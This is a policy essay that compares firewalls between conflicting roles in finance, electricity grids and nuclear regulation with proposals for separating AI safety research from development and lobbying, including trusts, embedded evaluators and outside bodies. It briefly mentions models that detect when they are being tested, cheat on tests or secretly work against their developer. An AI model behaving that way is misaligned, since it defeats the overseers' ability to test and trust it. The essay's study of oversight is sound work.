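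After one disciplinary case, an NASD executive congratulated the staff, saying there was "no better service quality we could have provided to our market maker customers", meaning the dealers. Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, said the NASD "simply looked the other way", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*.

The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. It had already moved the market and the regulator into separate subsidiaries, with half of each board drawn from outside the industry. It also committed $100 million to better surveillance and more enforcement staff. The split counts as a separate legal entity on the ladder of remedies, because the NASD still owned both subsidiaries.

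The split solved one problem, but it also contributed to Nasdaq's failure to pass warning signs to the regulatory subsidiary. In March 2002 a trading firm called MarketXT was buying from and selling to itself purely to collect rebates that Nasdaq paid for high volumes. A Nasdaq analyst spotted the pattern, and a supervisor thought the firm's explanation was implausible, but nobody told the subsidiary, whose automated systems had missed it. MarketXT and its affiliates also came to owe Nasdaq more than $2 million in fees, which strongly suggested that the firm was short of capital, but Nasdaq had no procedure for passing on that kind of information.

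The SEC (2005) offered several possible reasons why the Nasdaq staff stayed silent about the trades. They had no formal training in their regulatory duties, some officials may have thought the regulator was already investigating, and their division was trying to increase its share of this kind of trading. Other Nasdaq employees did refer three problems with MarketXT to the regulator that year, so the separation didn't stop all communication. But the committee that recommended the separation in 1995 had warned that regulators need "intimate knowledge of how the market works" and can't acquire it in isolation. Nasdaq also paid its regulator $76.7 million for the work in 2002.

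The NASD later sold Nasdaq, so the regulator and the exchange had separate owners. On 30 July 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms to form FINRA. FINRA began with authority over more than 5,000 firms and policed Nasdaq under contract, according to its *NASD and NYSE Member Regulation Combine* (2007).

FINRA is still partly an industry body. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* explains that small firms elect three board members, large firms three and mid-sized firms one. The public members don't depend on the firms' votes. Richard Ketchum, who was running FINRA in 2010, thought it important that most of the board "does not fear for its re-election by the membership".

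Securities firms fund FINRA through fees, but a firm that deals with the public generally has to join and can't hire a more lenient regulator instead. Bond issuers and audited companies can choose who judges them and take their business elsewhere. Some proposals would create a body similar to FINRA for AI. If developers had to pay its fees and had no say in who examined them, the fees would give the examiners much less reason to be lenient.

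### What a firewall can't remove

The financial firewalls mostly changed behaviour that a rule can describe. Bankers may no longer edit an analyst's report, and an auditor may no longer design the accounting system it will later check. But analysts still know which companies are the bank's clients, which may be why they remained reluctant to tell investors to sell those companies' shares. An AI developer could similarly ban its sales staff from contacting safety researchers, but the researchers would still know that a delayed launch might lower the value of their shares in the company.

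Biased judgments are easier to detect and correct for in finance than in AI. Researchers could compare ratings with bond prices and later defaults, and investors who distrusted an analyst could set their own price. No market puts a price on the chance that an AI model will escape human control, and most people hope the equivalent of a default never happens. Experts struggled to tell whether consulting had harmed audits even when they knew which companies had failed, so they will find it much harder to tell whether a developer's interests have distorted its safety reports.

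An AI evaluator also has fewer customers than a rating agency. A rating agency rates so many companies that it can usually afford to lose one, but an evaluator that earns the same amount from each of five frontier developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left. That would put it in roughly the position of the rating agencies before 2008, when a few investment banks brought in much of their work.

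Rating agencies and auditors judge other companies' work, so they are more like outside AI evaluators than a developer's own safety team. Analysts and bankers are a closer comparison because they worked for the same bank, but an analyst can value a company without speaking to a banker. Safety researchers need to talk to the people who trained the model, and a wall between them could hide problems as effectively as the one between Nasdaq and its regulator. A wall between safety researchers and lobbyists would hinder research much less, because researchers don't need lobbyists to study a model. The financial cases don't test such a wall directly, since none of their firewalls separated research from lobbying.

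## Energy: evidence from separated networks and regulators

Finance regulators mostly separated analysts from bankers without breaking up the bank. Governments have gone further with electricity companies, sometimes forcing them to sell part of the business. Different countries chose different remedies, which together cover almost every level of severity.

### A competitor that owns the wires

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to towns. Building two grids would be wasteful, so everyone who sells power in a region uses the same wires. If one utility owns those wires and some of the power stations, the owners of the other stations depend on a competitor to reach customers.

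Suppose a utility makes electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour and sells it to a factory for $45. An independent power station could supply the factory for $35, including a fair fee for using the utility's wires. The utility would lose its $5 profit on every megawatt-hour if it carried the rival's power, so it has a reason to claim that the line is full. The factory then goes on paying $10 more than it needs to. The utility can also obstruct its rival without refusing outright, by taking a year to study the rival's connection or by repairing the line in the week when the rival has most to sell. Lines do fill up and need repairs, so outsiders struggle to tell obstruction from ordinary caution.

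But the people who run a grid also learn things that its planners need to know. Engineers in the control room balance supply and demand from second to second, and they see which lines overload and which new technologies cause trouble. The *Review of GB energy system operation* (2021) by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, describes a "feedback loop" between the control room, the design of electricity markets and the planning of new lines. Ofgem expected this loop to matter more as the system became more complex. A government that breaks up a utility therefore has to decide which jobs to keep together as well as which to separate.

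### From separate staff to separate owners

The United States began with a mild remedy. In *Order No. 888* (1996), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sought to end "undue discrimination" in access to transmission lines. The order let utilities keep both their grids and their power stations but required them to carry rivals' electricity on standard published terms.

Equal terms were not enough, because a utility's traders could still profit from knowing before anyone else that a line was about to close. FERC therefore also required an electronic system that gave everyone information about the grid, and standards of conduct for utility staff. The present standards have three main parts:

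1. Grid staff must work independently of marketing staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Independent functioning rule*, marketing staff may not run the grid or have better access to its control centre than other customers have.
2. Nobody may carry secrets between them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *No conduit rule* (2008) bars a utility from using anyone as a go-between to give marketing staff non-public information about the grid. An engineer can't tell a consultant about Tuesday's line closure so that the consultant can tell the traders.
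3. If marketing staff get such information anyway, the utility must generally give all its customers equal access to it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2022).

The third rule would suit a frontier developer well, because its lobbyists could use a safety finding only once everyone else had it. The rule would need an exception for details that help attackers, such as unpatched software flaws.

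These walls don't separate duties at the top of a company. According to FindLaw's *FERC Standards of Conduct and Business Support Functions*, FERC accepted that at some level the same managers would be responsible for both the grid and sales. A similar wall in an AI company would not stop a chief executive from both overseeing safety research and writing to governors about bills.

By 1999 FERC had decided that separating staff inside a utility was not enough, and it encouraged utilities to hand control of their grids to regional operators. An independent system operator runs the grid, while the utility still owns the wires and earns money from them. Separating staff was unnecessary once a utility had given up control of its grid and could no longer see the sensitive information, so an older version of the staff-separation standards in the Code of Federal Regulations let such a utility ask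 for an exemption.

In 2009 the European Union let its members choose among three models for separating networks. The mildest, the independent transmission operator, leaves the grid in a subsidiary of the energy group. The subsidiary has its own staff, brand and compliance officer, and senior managers must wait for a set period before moving between it and the rest of the group.

| Arrangement | Who owns the grid | Who runs it |
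|---|---|---|
| Separate staff (US, 1996) | The utility | A separate group of the utility's employees |
| Independent transmission operator (EU) | A subsidiary of the energy group | The same subsidiary |
| Independent system operator (US and EU) | The utility or energy group | An outside organization |
| Separate ownership (EU) | A company that doesn't control power stations or sell power | The same company |

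The European Commission preferred separate ownership. *Ownership Unbundling of Electricity Distribution Networks* (Nillesen and Pollitt, 2019) describes an emerging consensus that high-voltage grids should have separate owners or at least independent operators.

### Britain's system operator

National Grid, a publicly traded company, had a different conflict of interest. It made money from wires rather than power stations. It owned the high-voltage lines in England and Wales and ran the electricity system for all of Great Britain. As operator, it advised on whether the country needed new lines, and it earned a return for building them.

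In April 2019 the operator became a separate legal entity within the National Grid group. Less than two years later, Ofgem recommended making it fully independent. Staff could still build careers across the group's companies, and the group's leaders didn't always distinguish the operator from the other companies when they spoke to the press. The operator's actions also affected National Grid's share price.

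Ofgem feared that the operator might exaggerate the need for new lines, design competitions that favoured its sister companies, or give the government biased advice. One of its examples was a proposal to let electricity prices vary by location. Higher prices where power is scarce would encourage companies to build power stations there, so the country would need fewer new lines and could save billions of pounds. An operator owned by a company that builds lines might have good engineering reasons to advise against the proposal, but ministers would still wonder about its motives.

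Neither Ofgem nor the government found that National Grid had deliberately exploited its position. *Future of the System Operator* (2021), published by BEIS, then the energy department, based the case for a split largely on trust. The government wanted the operator to plan much more of the system and advise on how to reach net zero emissions, but suspicion of its motives made it hard to give it that work. The same argument could apply to a frontier developer with a spotless record if legislators can't make full use of its expertise because they don't know how far to trust it.

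A grid operator has a reason to ask for too much spare capacity, because people blame it for blackouts and it doesn't pay for the capacity. A panel of technical experts made this point about National Grid's operator, according to New Power's *Ten-week consultation by BEIS and Ofgem tees-up long-expected change for system operator*. BEIS assumed that an independent operator would be just as cautious and counted no savings from reduced caution. An independent AI evaluator could become too cautious in the same way if the public blamed it for accidents but not for needless delays.

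BEIS compared three versions of the split. The figures in this table are present values for the years to 2050 and exclude the price of buying the operator.

| What the new body would do | Cost of setting it up and running it separately | Expected savings |
|---|---|---|
| Run and plan the electricity system | £50m to £140m | £210m to £2.5bn in electricity costs |
| Also plan the gas network | £90m to £270m | A further £80m to £600m |
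| Also run the gas network from day to day | £260m to £790m, plus £70m to £410m in lost cooperation | Nothing further |

The savings are much less certain than they look. BEIS assumed that better planning would cut costs by 1% to 5% and applied those percentages to very large bills. It called the ranges illustrative, and no measured result from an earlier split supports them.

The estimate for gas is more informative because it identifies what would be lost in a split. Compressors push gas through pipelines. If a pipeline is getting congested, a company that owns and runs the network can postpone compressor maintenance. A separate operator would more often have to pay traders to change how much gas they put in or take out. BEIS, using an approach from the consultants FTI, assumed about three such payments a year, compared with a historical average of 0.4. The government chose the version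 that moved gas planning to the new body and left daily operation with the pipeline owner.

On 1 October 2024 the government bought the operator for £630 million and renamed it the National Energy System Operator (NESO). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2024) points out that NESO is the same company with a new owner and wider duties. NESO kept all the operator's electricity work and added strategic network planning and long-term forecasting, as Ofgem's *Funding the transition to a Future System Operator* (2023) had proposed.

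NESO's first two years have gone badly in several respects. In September 2026 Ofgem found that NESO's reform of the queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid had failed in multiple ways, according to *UK grid connections reform mishandled, regulator finds* (2026). The National Audit Office's *Upgrading the electricity transmission network* (2026) reports difficulty upgrading the grid fast enough for the government's plan for clean power by 2030, though companies other than NESO own and build the lines.

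There was also a dispute over whether NESO had told staff to suppress records during a heatwave in June 2026. An independent review found no evidence that it had, according to EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026), but Ofgem continued to examine whether workplace culture or worries about reputation had affected operations. NESO's chief executive, Fintan Slye, who had also run the operator under National Grid, resigned in December after a report found cultural and governance problems, according to Young's *Neso boss Fintan Slye resigns as government backs fresh leadership* (2026). Business Quarter's *NESO chief resigns amid governance scrutiny* (2026) reports that regulators are still investigating.

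None of these complaints is about NESO favouring National Grid, which the split was meant to prevent. It is also far too early to look for savings that BEIS projected over decades. But a public body without shareholders still has a reputation to protect, so moving AI safety research into one would not remove every reason to hide bad news.

### Forced sales in New Zealand and the Netherlands

New Zealand and the Netherlands took a more drastic step by forcing companies that owned distribution networks, the local wires that carry electricity to homes, to stop selling electricity. New Zealand introduced this split in 1998 and the Netherlands in 2009. Nillesen and Pollitt compared the years before and after each one.

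| | New Zealand before | New Zealand after | Netherlands before | Netherlands after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest retailers' market share | 37% | 70% | 81% | 82% |
| Retailers' gross margin | 21% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| Minutes without power per customer | 125 | 77 | 25 | 22 |
| Interruptions per customer | 6.1 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Network companies' gross margin | 49% | 62% | 45% | 46% |

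New Zealand passed a law separating electricity networks from retailers to increase competition, but competition fell. Most network companies had sold their retail businesses by April 1999, and the new retailers soon all merged with companies that owned power stations. By 2005 the five largest of these merged companies had about 99% of the retail market. After years of complaints about high prices, the government strengthened the regulator and relaxed the separation rules.

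The networks' running costs fell by about a quarter per kilowatt-hour, but their margins rose, so customers didn't get the benefit. Power cuts became shorter but more frequent. There was no similar group of companies that had not been split to compare them with, so the split may not have caused all of these changes.

None of the Dutch changes in the table was statistically significant, but splitting one company, Nuon, cost €137 million, or about €70 per customer. The Dutch companies' credit ratings also fell overall, which raised their borrowing costs by an estimated 0.15 percentage points. On €11 billion of debt, that comes to €16.5 million a year, or about €2 for each of 8 million customers. In New Zealand, the one-off cost of separation was about €130 per customer.

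The Dutch also acted alone, and about 60% of their retail customers now buy from companies that own networks in other countries, where the law allows it. If a country broke up its own AI developers, its customers could likewise buy from foreign developers that still combined all three roles.

Nillesen and Pollitt also reviewed 23 studies of separating local networks. Of the 20 that looked at costs, 16 counted against separation, two favoured it and two were inconclusive. The evidence on competition was more mixed, with three studies in favour, five against and four inconclusive. Both studies that found a cost benefit were about New Zealand, which had forced companies to split. Many of the unfavourable studies estimated how much integrated companies in countries such as Switzerland, Spain and Italy saved by doing several jobs. A forced split would lose some of those savings, but managers who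 have to concentrate on one business may find others.

This review has its own conflict of interest, because Dansk Energi, the trade association for Danish energy companies, paid for it while Denmark's government was considering a similar split. Nillesen and Pollitt's earlier paper on New Zealand, *Ownership Unbundling in Electricity Distribution* (2008), found no gain in competition but lower costs and better service, and concluded that separation could benefit Europe. The 2019 summary states that the New Zealand split did not improve network quality, although the paper itself credits the split with better service. The disappointing Dutch results are a legitimate reason for the gloomier conclusion, and readers can check the figures. Still, someone who read only the summary would get a worse impression of separation than the data support.

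These results are consistent with the consensus on high-voltage grids. Whoever runs a national grid helps decide which power stations can sell their electricity. The owner of the local wires has less power over competitors, so there is less to gain from separation. Separation is most likely to be worthwhile where one function gives a company a lot of power over the people who depend on it.

### The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission

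From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had the conflicting jobs of encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and making sure the stations were safe. During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too weak. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs.

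On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the breakup, records that both successors began work on 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

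In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission investigated the new regulator, the NRC. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a section of its overview, the commission reported evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. An NRC commissioner had told the commission that the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

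The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also described how the NRC labelled a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and could then license each plant without solving it. AI developers share safety problems too. For example, several developers' models show signs of detecting when they are being tested. If every developer treats that as a problem for the whole field, none of them has to delay a launch to solve it.

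GAO, Congress's auditor, also criticized the NRC. Its 1980 report, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the agency's performance slow, indecisive and cautious, "in a word, complacent". GAO mainly blamed weak leadership, but added that the NRC relied too heavily on the AEC's policies and procedures. All the alternatives GAO considered, such as replacing the commissioners with a single administrator, would have kept the regulator separate.

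Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, complains instead that the end of the AEC was a major turning point for the industry, which lost a single agency responsible for research, development and regulation. It's hard to say how much the breakup mattered, because in the same years growth in electricity demand slowed and reactors became more expensive to build.

Both sets of critics could be right about different periods, since an agency can start out too friendly to an industry and later become too hard on it. The early years are more relevant to AI. The law changed the NRC's duties on a single day, but the NRC kept many of the AEC's habits for at least five years. An independent institute that hired most of its staff from frontier developers might keep the developers' assumptions for as long, even if none of the staff owned shares in those companies.

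### A grid stays still

A high-voltage line lasts for decades, and outsiders can measure the electricity flowing through it. Even so, Ofgem found checking the operator's analysis laborious, because the operator knew much more about the system. Frontier AI models are harder to inspect and change much faster. Anthropic alone went through at least three versions of its most capable model between April and November 2026.

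When Britain bought its system operator, the engineers' knowledge stayed useful because they kept running the same grid. A safety team that left a developer would take detailed knowledge of the current model, but within months it would need to study a new one, and the developer would control access to it. The Dutch law of 2006 did not separate the last of the large energy companies until 2017. A similar delay in AI would span many generations of models, so losing the equivalent of the gas engineers' daily cooperation would do serious harm.

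The rules on information depend much less on a stable asset. A ban on giving lobbyists unpublished findings, and a duty to share any that reach them, would work the same way however often the models changed.

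## Arrangements for separating the roles in AI

Frontier developers have set up bodies to oversee the company or let outsiders check its work, and governments and nonprofits have built their own research groups. No government has yet forced a frontier developer to sell or spin off its safety research. The existing arrangements can be compared by which role moves, who pays for it, who appoints the people, what access they have, and who can delay or redact what they publish.

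### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that permits directors to consider the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public. Anthropic didn't think this was enough, so it gave a trust the power to choose some of the company's directors, and eventually most of them.

The only role that moves to the trustees is choosing directors. The trustees advise the company, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They don't run tests, and they can stop a launch only through the directors they chose.

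Anthropic says existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they can still hope to benefit from it, as Cuéllar left the trust in 2026 for a senior advocacy job at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees serving in October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

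According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026. By October one of their four seats was vacant, which left them with three of the six filled seats and no majority. The chief executive could break a tie, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. A vacancy could again leave the appointees without a majority under the structure Anthropic adopted for its listing, because in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, whether or not they are filled.

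A supermajority of shareholders can also amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and the size of that supermajority grows over time. Lawyers who worked on the trust described this mechanism in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), calling it a "failsafe" that protects shareholders against the trustees. According to Fortune (2026), a supermajority of investors can end the trust altogether. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how many votes that would take. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

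Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Both groups would lose wealth if the trust's directors delayed a model. But on this reading the founders can't overrule the trust alone, so employees who wanted the delay could protect it by refusing to join them. The founders' special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it, but the trust's share has no expiry date. The trust could therefore matter more in twenty years than it does now.

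### The OpenAI Foundation

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business under terms the company settled with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The Foundation appoints the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model, a power that Anthropic's trustees lack.

The Foundation is less independent of the company in other ways. It received about a quarter of the company's shares, so it gains financially when OpenAI does well. At first, nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, did not. A director who has approved a launch schedule for the company is badly placed to question it on behalf of the Foundation.

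A critic of the structure told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if it had trouble listing its shares at a reasonable price. Both attorneys general would have to agree to the change, whereas Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without any outsider's permission.

### Evaluators inside the building

A trust or foundation relies on what the company tells it. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with staff-like access to a developer's systems and records, are supposed to find things out for themselves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks also come from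 a company's own use of a model before release, or depend on whether its monitors cover everything the model does.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators this kind of access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic let in six people from METR in October. Until then, METR had often worked with much less access. Jurkovic and colleagues based the review METR published that month solely on Anthropic's internal risk report.

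Under the new terms, Anthropic can no longer veto a report, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic provides the METR team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

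OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. All four are credible, but the agreements are much more limited than the "employee level" access Altman promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. The table combines the announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators with the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

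| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from models and safety practices | Six people, ongoing | Like an employee's | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitors | Two assessments intended | Versions of the model from during training; training and monitoring records | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
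| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Redactions; conditions on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning | Redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
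| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | An ongoing collaboration | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also get the unredacted report.

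The ban on publishing results about internal models is hard to reconcile with Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public. Its public report could cover only released models, so a legislator deciding whether to regulate a developer's internal use of AI would learn little from it.

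Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), restricts a different kind of evidence. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee, such as an engineer's remark that a monitor was switched off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. The paper describes Apollo's right to explain its limitations in public as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI also can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

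A company can reasonably ask to delay a report that describes a security hole. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. But models launch quickly. If a company gets 30 days to fix a fault and launches the model in two weeks, customers will start using it before they can read about the fault.

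Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work than inspection, as Mowshowitz noted. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Apollo markets a monitoring product called Watcher, and if it sold Watcher to a developer it was assessing, it would be in the same position as the auditors who also sold consulting. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI.

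Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, with six evaluators among about 5,300 employees. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks.

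Gyges is right that outside evaluators lack authority, but the conclusion goes too far. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's August report gave outsiders information they would not otherwise have had. An evaluator that can only embarrass a company is still worth having, as long as nobody confuses it with a regulator. A law could give evaluators authority by requiring companies to grant them access and penalizing any company that withdrew it.

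Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such work may achieve little if its findings hardly influence decisions. None of the announced terms requires a developer to wait for an evaluator's report before training or releasing a model.

### How independent is the Anthropic Institute?

The Anthropic Institute, which includes the Frontier Red Team, is part of Anthropic. The company pays for it and employs its staff, who have employee access. Any freedom they have to publish depends on company policy.

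Its head, Jack Clark, is Anthropic's former head of policy and one of the seven founders who together control most shareholder votes. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. So a person who leads research into the dangers of Anthropic's models also helps control the company and has a fortune that depends on its success. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but the remaining 20% is still worth billions.

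Clark's position has an advantage because a founder can get the chief executive's attention when a middle manager can't. The Mythos finding did lead Anthropic to hold back a product. But legislators weighing Anthropic's requests should not treat the Institute as an independent source. Its findings deserve the same trust as the company's other research, which is considerable when outsiders can check the results.

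Anthropic could make the Institute more independent while keeping it inside the company. It could appoint a head who isn't a founder, publish a list of the studies the Institute begins, and let the Institute release results without the policy team's approval. These would be ordinary firewall rules, and an embedded evaluator could check whether Anthropic was following them.

### Bodies outside the companies

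Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body, which would take over some of the work of defining safe practice from individual developers. Its independence from them would depend largely on whether it resembles FINRA, which securities firms fund but generally can't avoid, or a rating agency, whose customers can leave.

FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can survive angering any one of them. If three developers shared the cost of a standards body equally, each would provide a third of its budget and could cripple it by leaving. The founders would also be tempted to write standards that they already met and smaller rivals didn't. Compulsory fees and a majority of outside directors would help with both problems, but the fees would require a law.

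Government institutes have more secure funding. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and officials appoint their leaders. Both depend largely on developers' cooperation for access to models before release. The quality of their evaluations is another concern. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an April 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, describes government evaluations as broken in its title. The same issue reported that the American centre was about to get a new director, and a government evaluator's priorities can change with the politicians who oversee it.

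Governments also have their own interests. The US government tests Anthropic's models and is a possible customer for them, and in June it took two of the models off the market after warnings from other companies. An institute inside such a government may struggle to persuade everyone that it gave a bad grade for purely technical reasons.

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is more independent of the developers. It does its own safety research, and no developer can redact its papers. It has over $200 million from Canada and Germany, so it doesn't have to please investors, but it does depend on the two governments staying interested. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but it may be less than Anthropic spent on computing for safety research in a single quarter.

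An independent laboratory such as LawZero can develop safety methods and test them on models that anyone can download, but it can't discover that a developer's newest model is cheating on its tests unless the developer gives it access. LawZero therefore complements embedded evaluators but doesn't replace them.

### Separating the lobbying

A developer could separate advocacy from research much more easily than safety from engineering. Several proposals would partly separate these roles.

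A company could publish what it asks legislators for. OpenAI (2026) has published a policy agenda covering safety, young users, jobs and energy, and Anthropic published its framework in June. But Anthropic's leaked draft was weaker than its framework, so legislators and voters need to see the text that a company hands over. A rule might require companies to publish any draft within a week of giving it to a legislator's office. Lobbyists could avoid the rule by making their requests by phone, and some offices would rather work on early drafts in private. Even so, written clauses are the part of lobbying most likely to end up in a statute, and they are easy to publish.

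Safety staff could also testify for themselves. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to punish staff who raised concerns about risk, including those who went public after internal channels failed. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. Neither quite covers a researcher answering a Senate committee's question about whether 30 days is long enough to test a model. For such testimony, a company could promise to check only for secrets and dangerous details. OpenAI has already accepted a similar limit with Apollo, whose findings it can't remove for being unfavourable.

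Outside evaluators can fill part of this gap. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI. He can speak without being prepared by a developer's lobbyists, although he may not want to lose access to the companies he describes.

Another rule would bar lobbyists from editing research or seeing it before publication. Securities firms already bar bankers from reviewing analysts' drafts, and American utilities can't pass non-public information about the grid to their traders. A developer could adopt both rules quickly. It would also need to record who asked for changes to each paper, because a firewall can fail, as Warner-Lambert's did.

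The most ambitious proposal is to put policy research in a separate body. Economists there could publish a study of job losses without anyone expecting them to announce OpenAI's solution at the same time. They would need OpenAI's data on how people use its models, so an access agreement would matter here too.

### The options against earlier failures

This table lists where each arrangement is likely to fail, judging by analogy with scandals in other industries. A well-written contract or law could change several of the entries.

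| Arrangement | Bad results go unpublished, as in drug trials | The judge depends on the judged, as with bond ratings | Separation stops warnings getting through, as at Nasdaq | Old loyalties persist, as at the nuclear regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or foundation | Little help | Helps if overseers have no stake | Low risk | Some risk, as the company helps choose them |
| Embedded evaluators | Helps, apart from redactions | Remains, as the developer chooses them and can end access | Low risk | Some risk, from shared offices and friendships |
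| Joint standards body | Helps if it demands full reporting | Depends on whether members can leave | Some risk | High risk |
| Government institute | Helps if it publishes | Mostly solved | Some risk, as it sees what developers hand over | Some risk, if it hires from developers |
| Independent laboratory | No help with developers' own results | Mostly solved | High risk | Low risk |
| Firewall around lobbying | Helps when lobbyists would have interfered | No help | Low risk | High risk of a rule that exists only on paper |
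| Safety team spun off, parent still pays | Helps | Remains | High risk | High risk at first |

### A safety team leaves home

In a hypothetical spin-off, a developer moves its 200 safety researchers into a new nonprofit. A contract guarantees them access to all the developer's models for ten years. The developer provides nearly all of the nonprofit's $300 million annual budget and decides every two years whether to renew the funding.

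While the team was inside, it made 30 important findings a year. It published 18 of them, and the developer's engineers acted on 15. The numbers are invented, but the direction of each change is what one would expect:

| Each year | Inside the company | Spun off, with access | Spun off, access withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important findings | 30 | 27 | 10 |
| Published | 18 | 24 | 10 |
| Acted on by the developer | 15 | 9 | 2 |

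With access, the nonprofit loses some time to paperwork and security checks, but it publishes everything except three findings that would help attackers. The parent's policy team can't edit its papers, and product managers can't borrow its researchers for a launch. The separation changes much less if the researchers keep their shares in the parent instead of selling them, because they still lose money when a launch slips.

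The nonprofit still depends on its former parent for money. If an alarming report made the parent 10 percentage points less likely to renew two years' funding, worth $600 million, publishing it would have an expected cost of $60 million. That would pay for 40 researchers and their computing power for a year. The nonprofit's director would be aware of this even if the parent never mentioned it. Rating agencies have the same conflict of interest under the issuer-pays arrangement, but the nonprofit's is worse because it has only one customer.

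An endowment would solve that problem. At a spending rate of 4% a year, a $300 million annual budget needs an endowment of $7.5 billion. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. If 240 million shares are worth more than $20 billion, the fund is worth more than $70 billion, and about a tenth of it would cover the endowment. The nonprofit would have to sell the shares first, because otherwise its endowment would lose value whenever it found something alarming.

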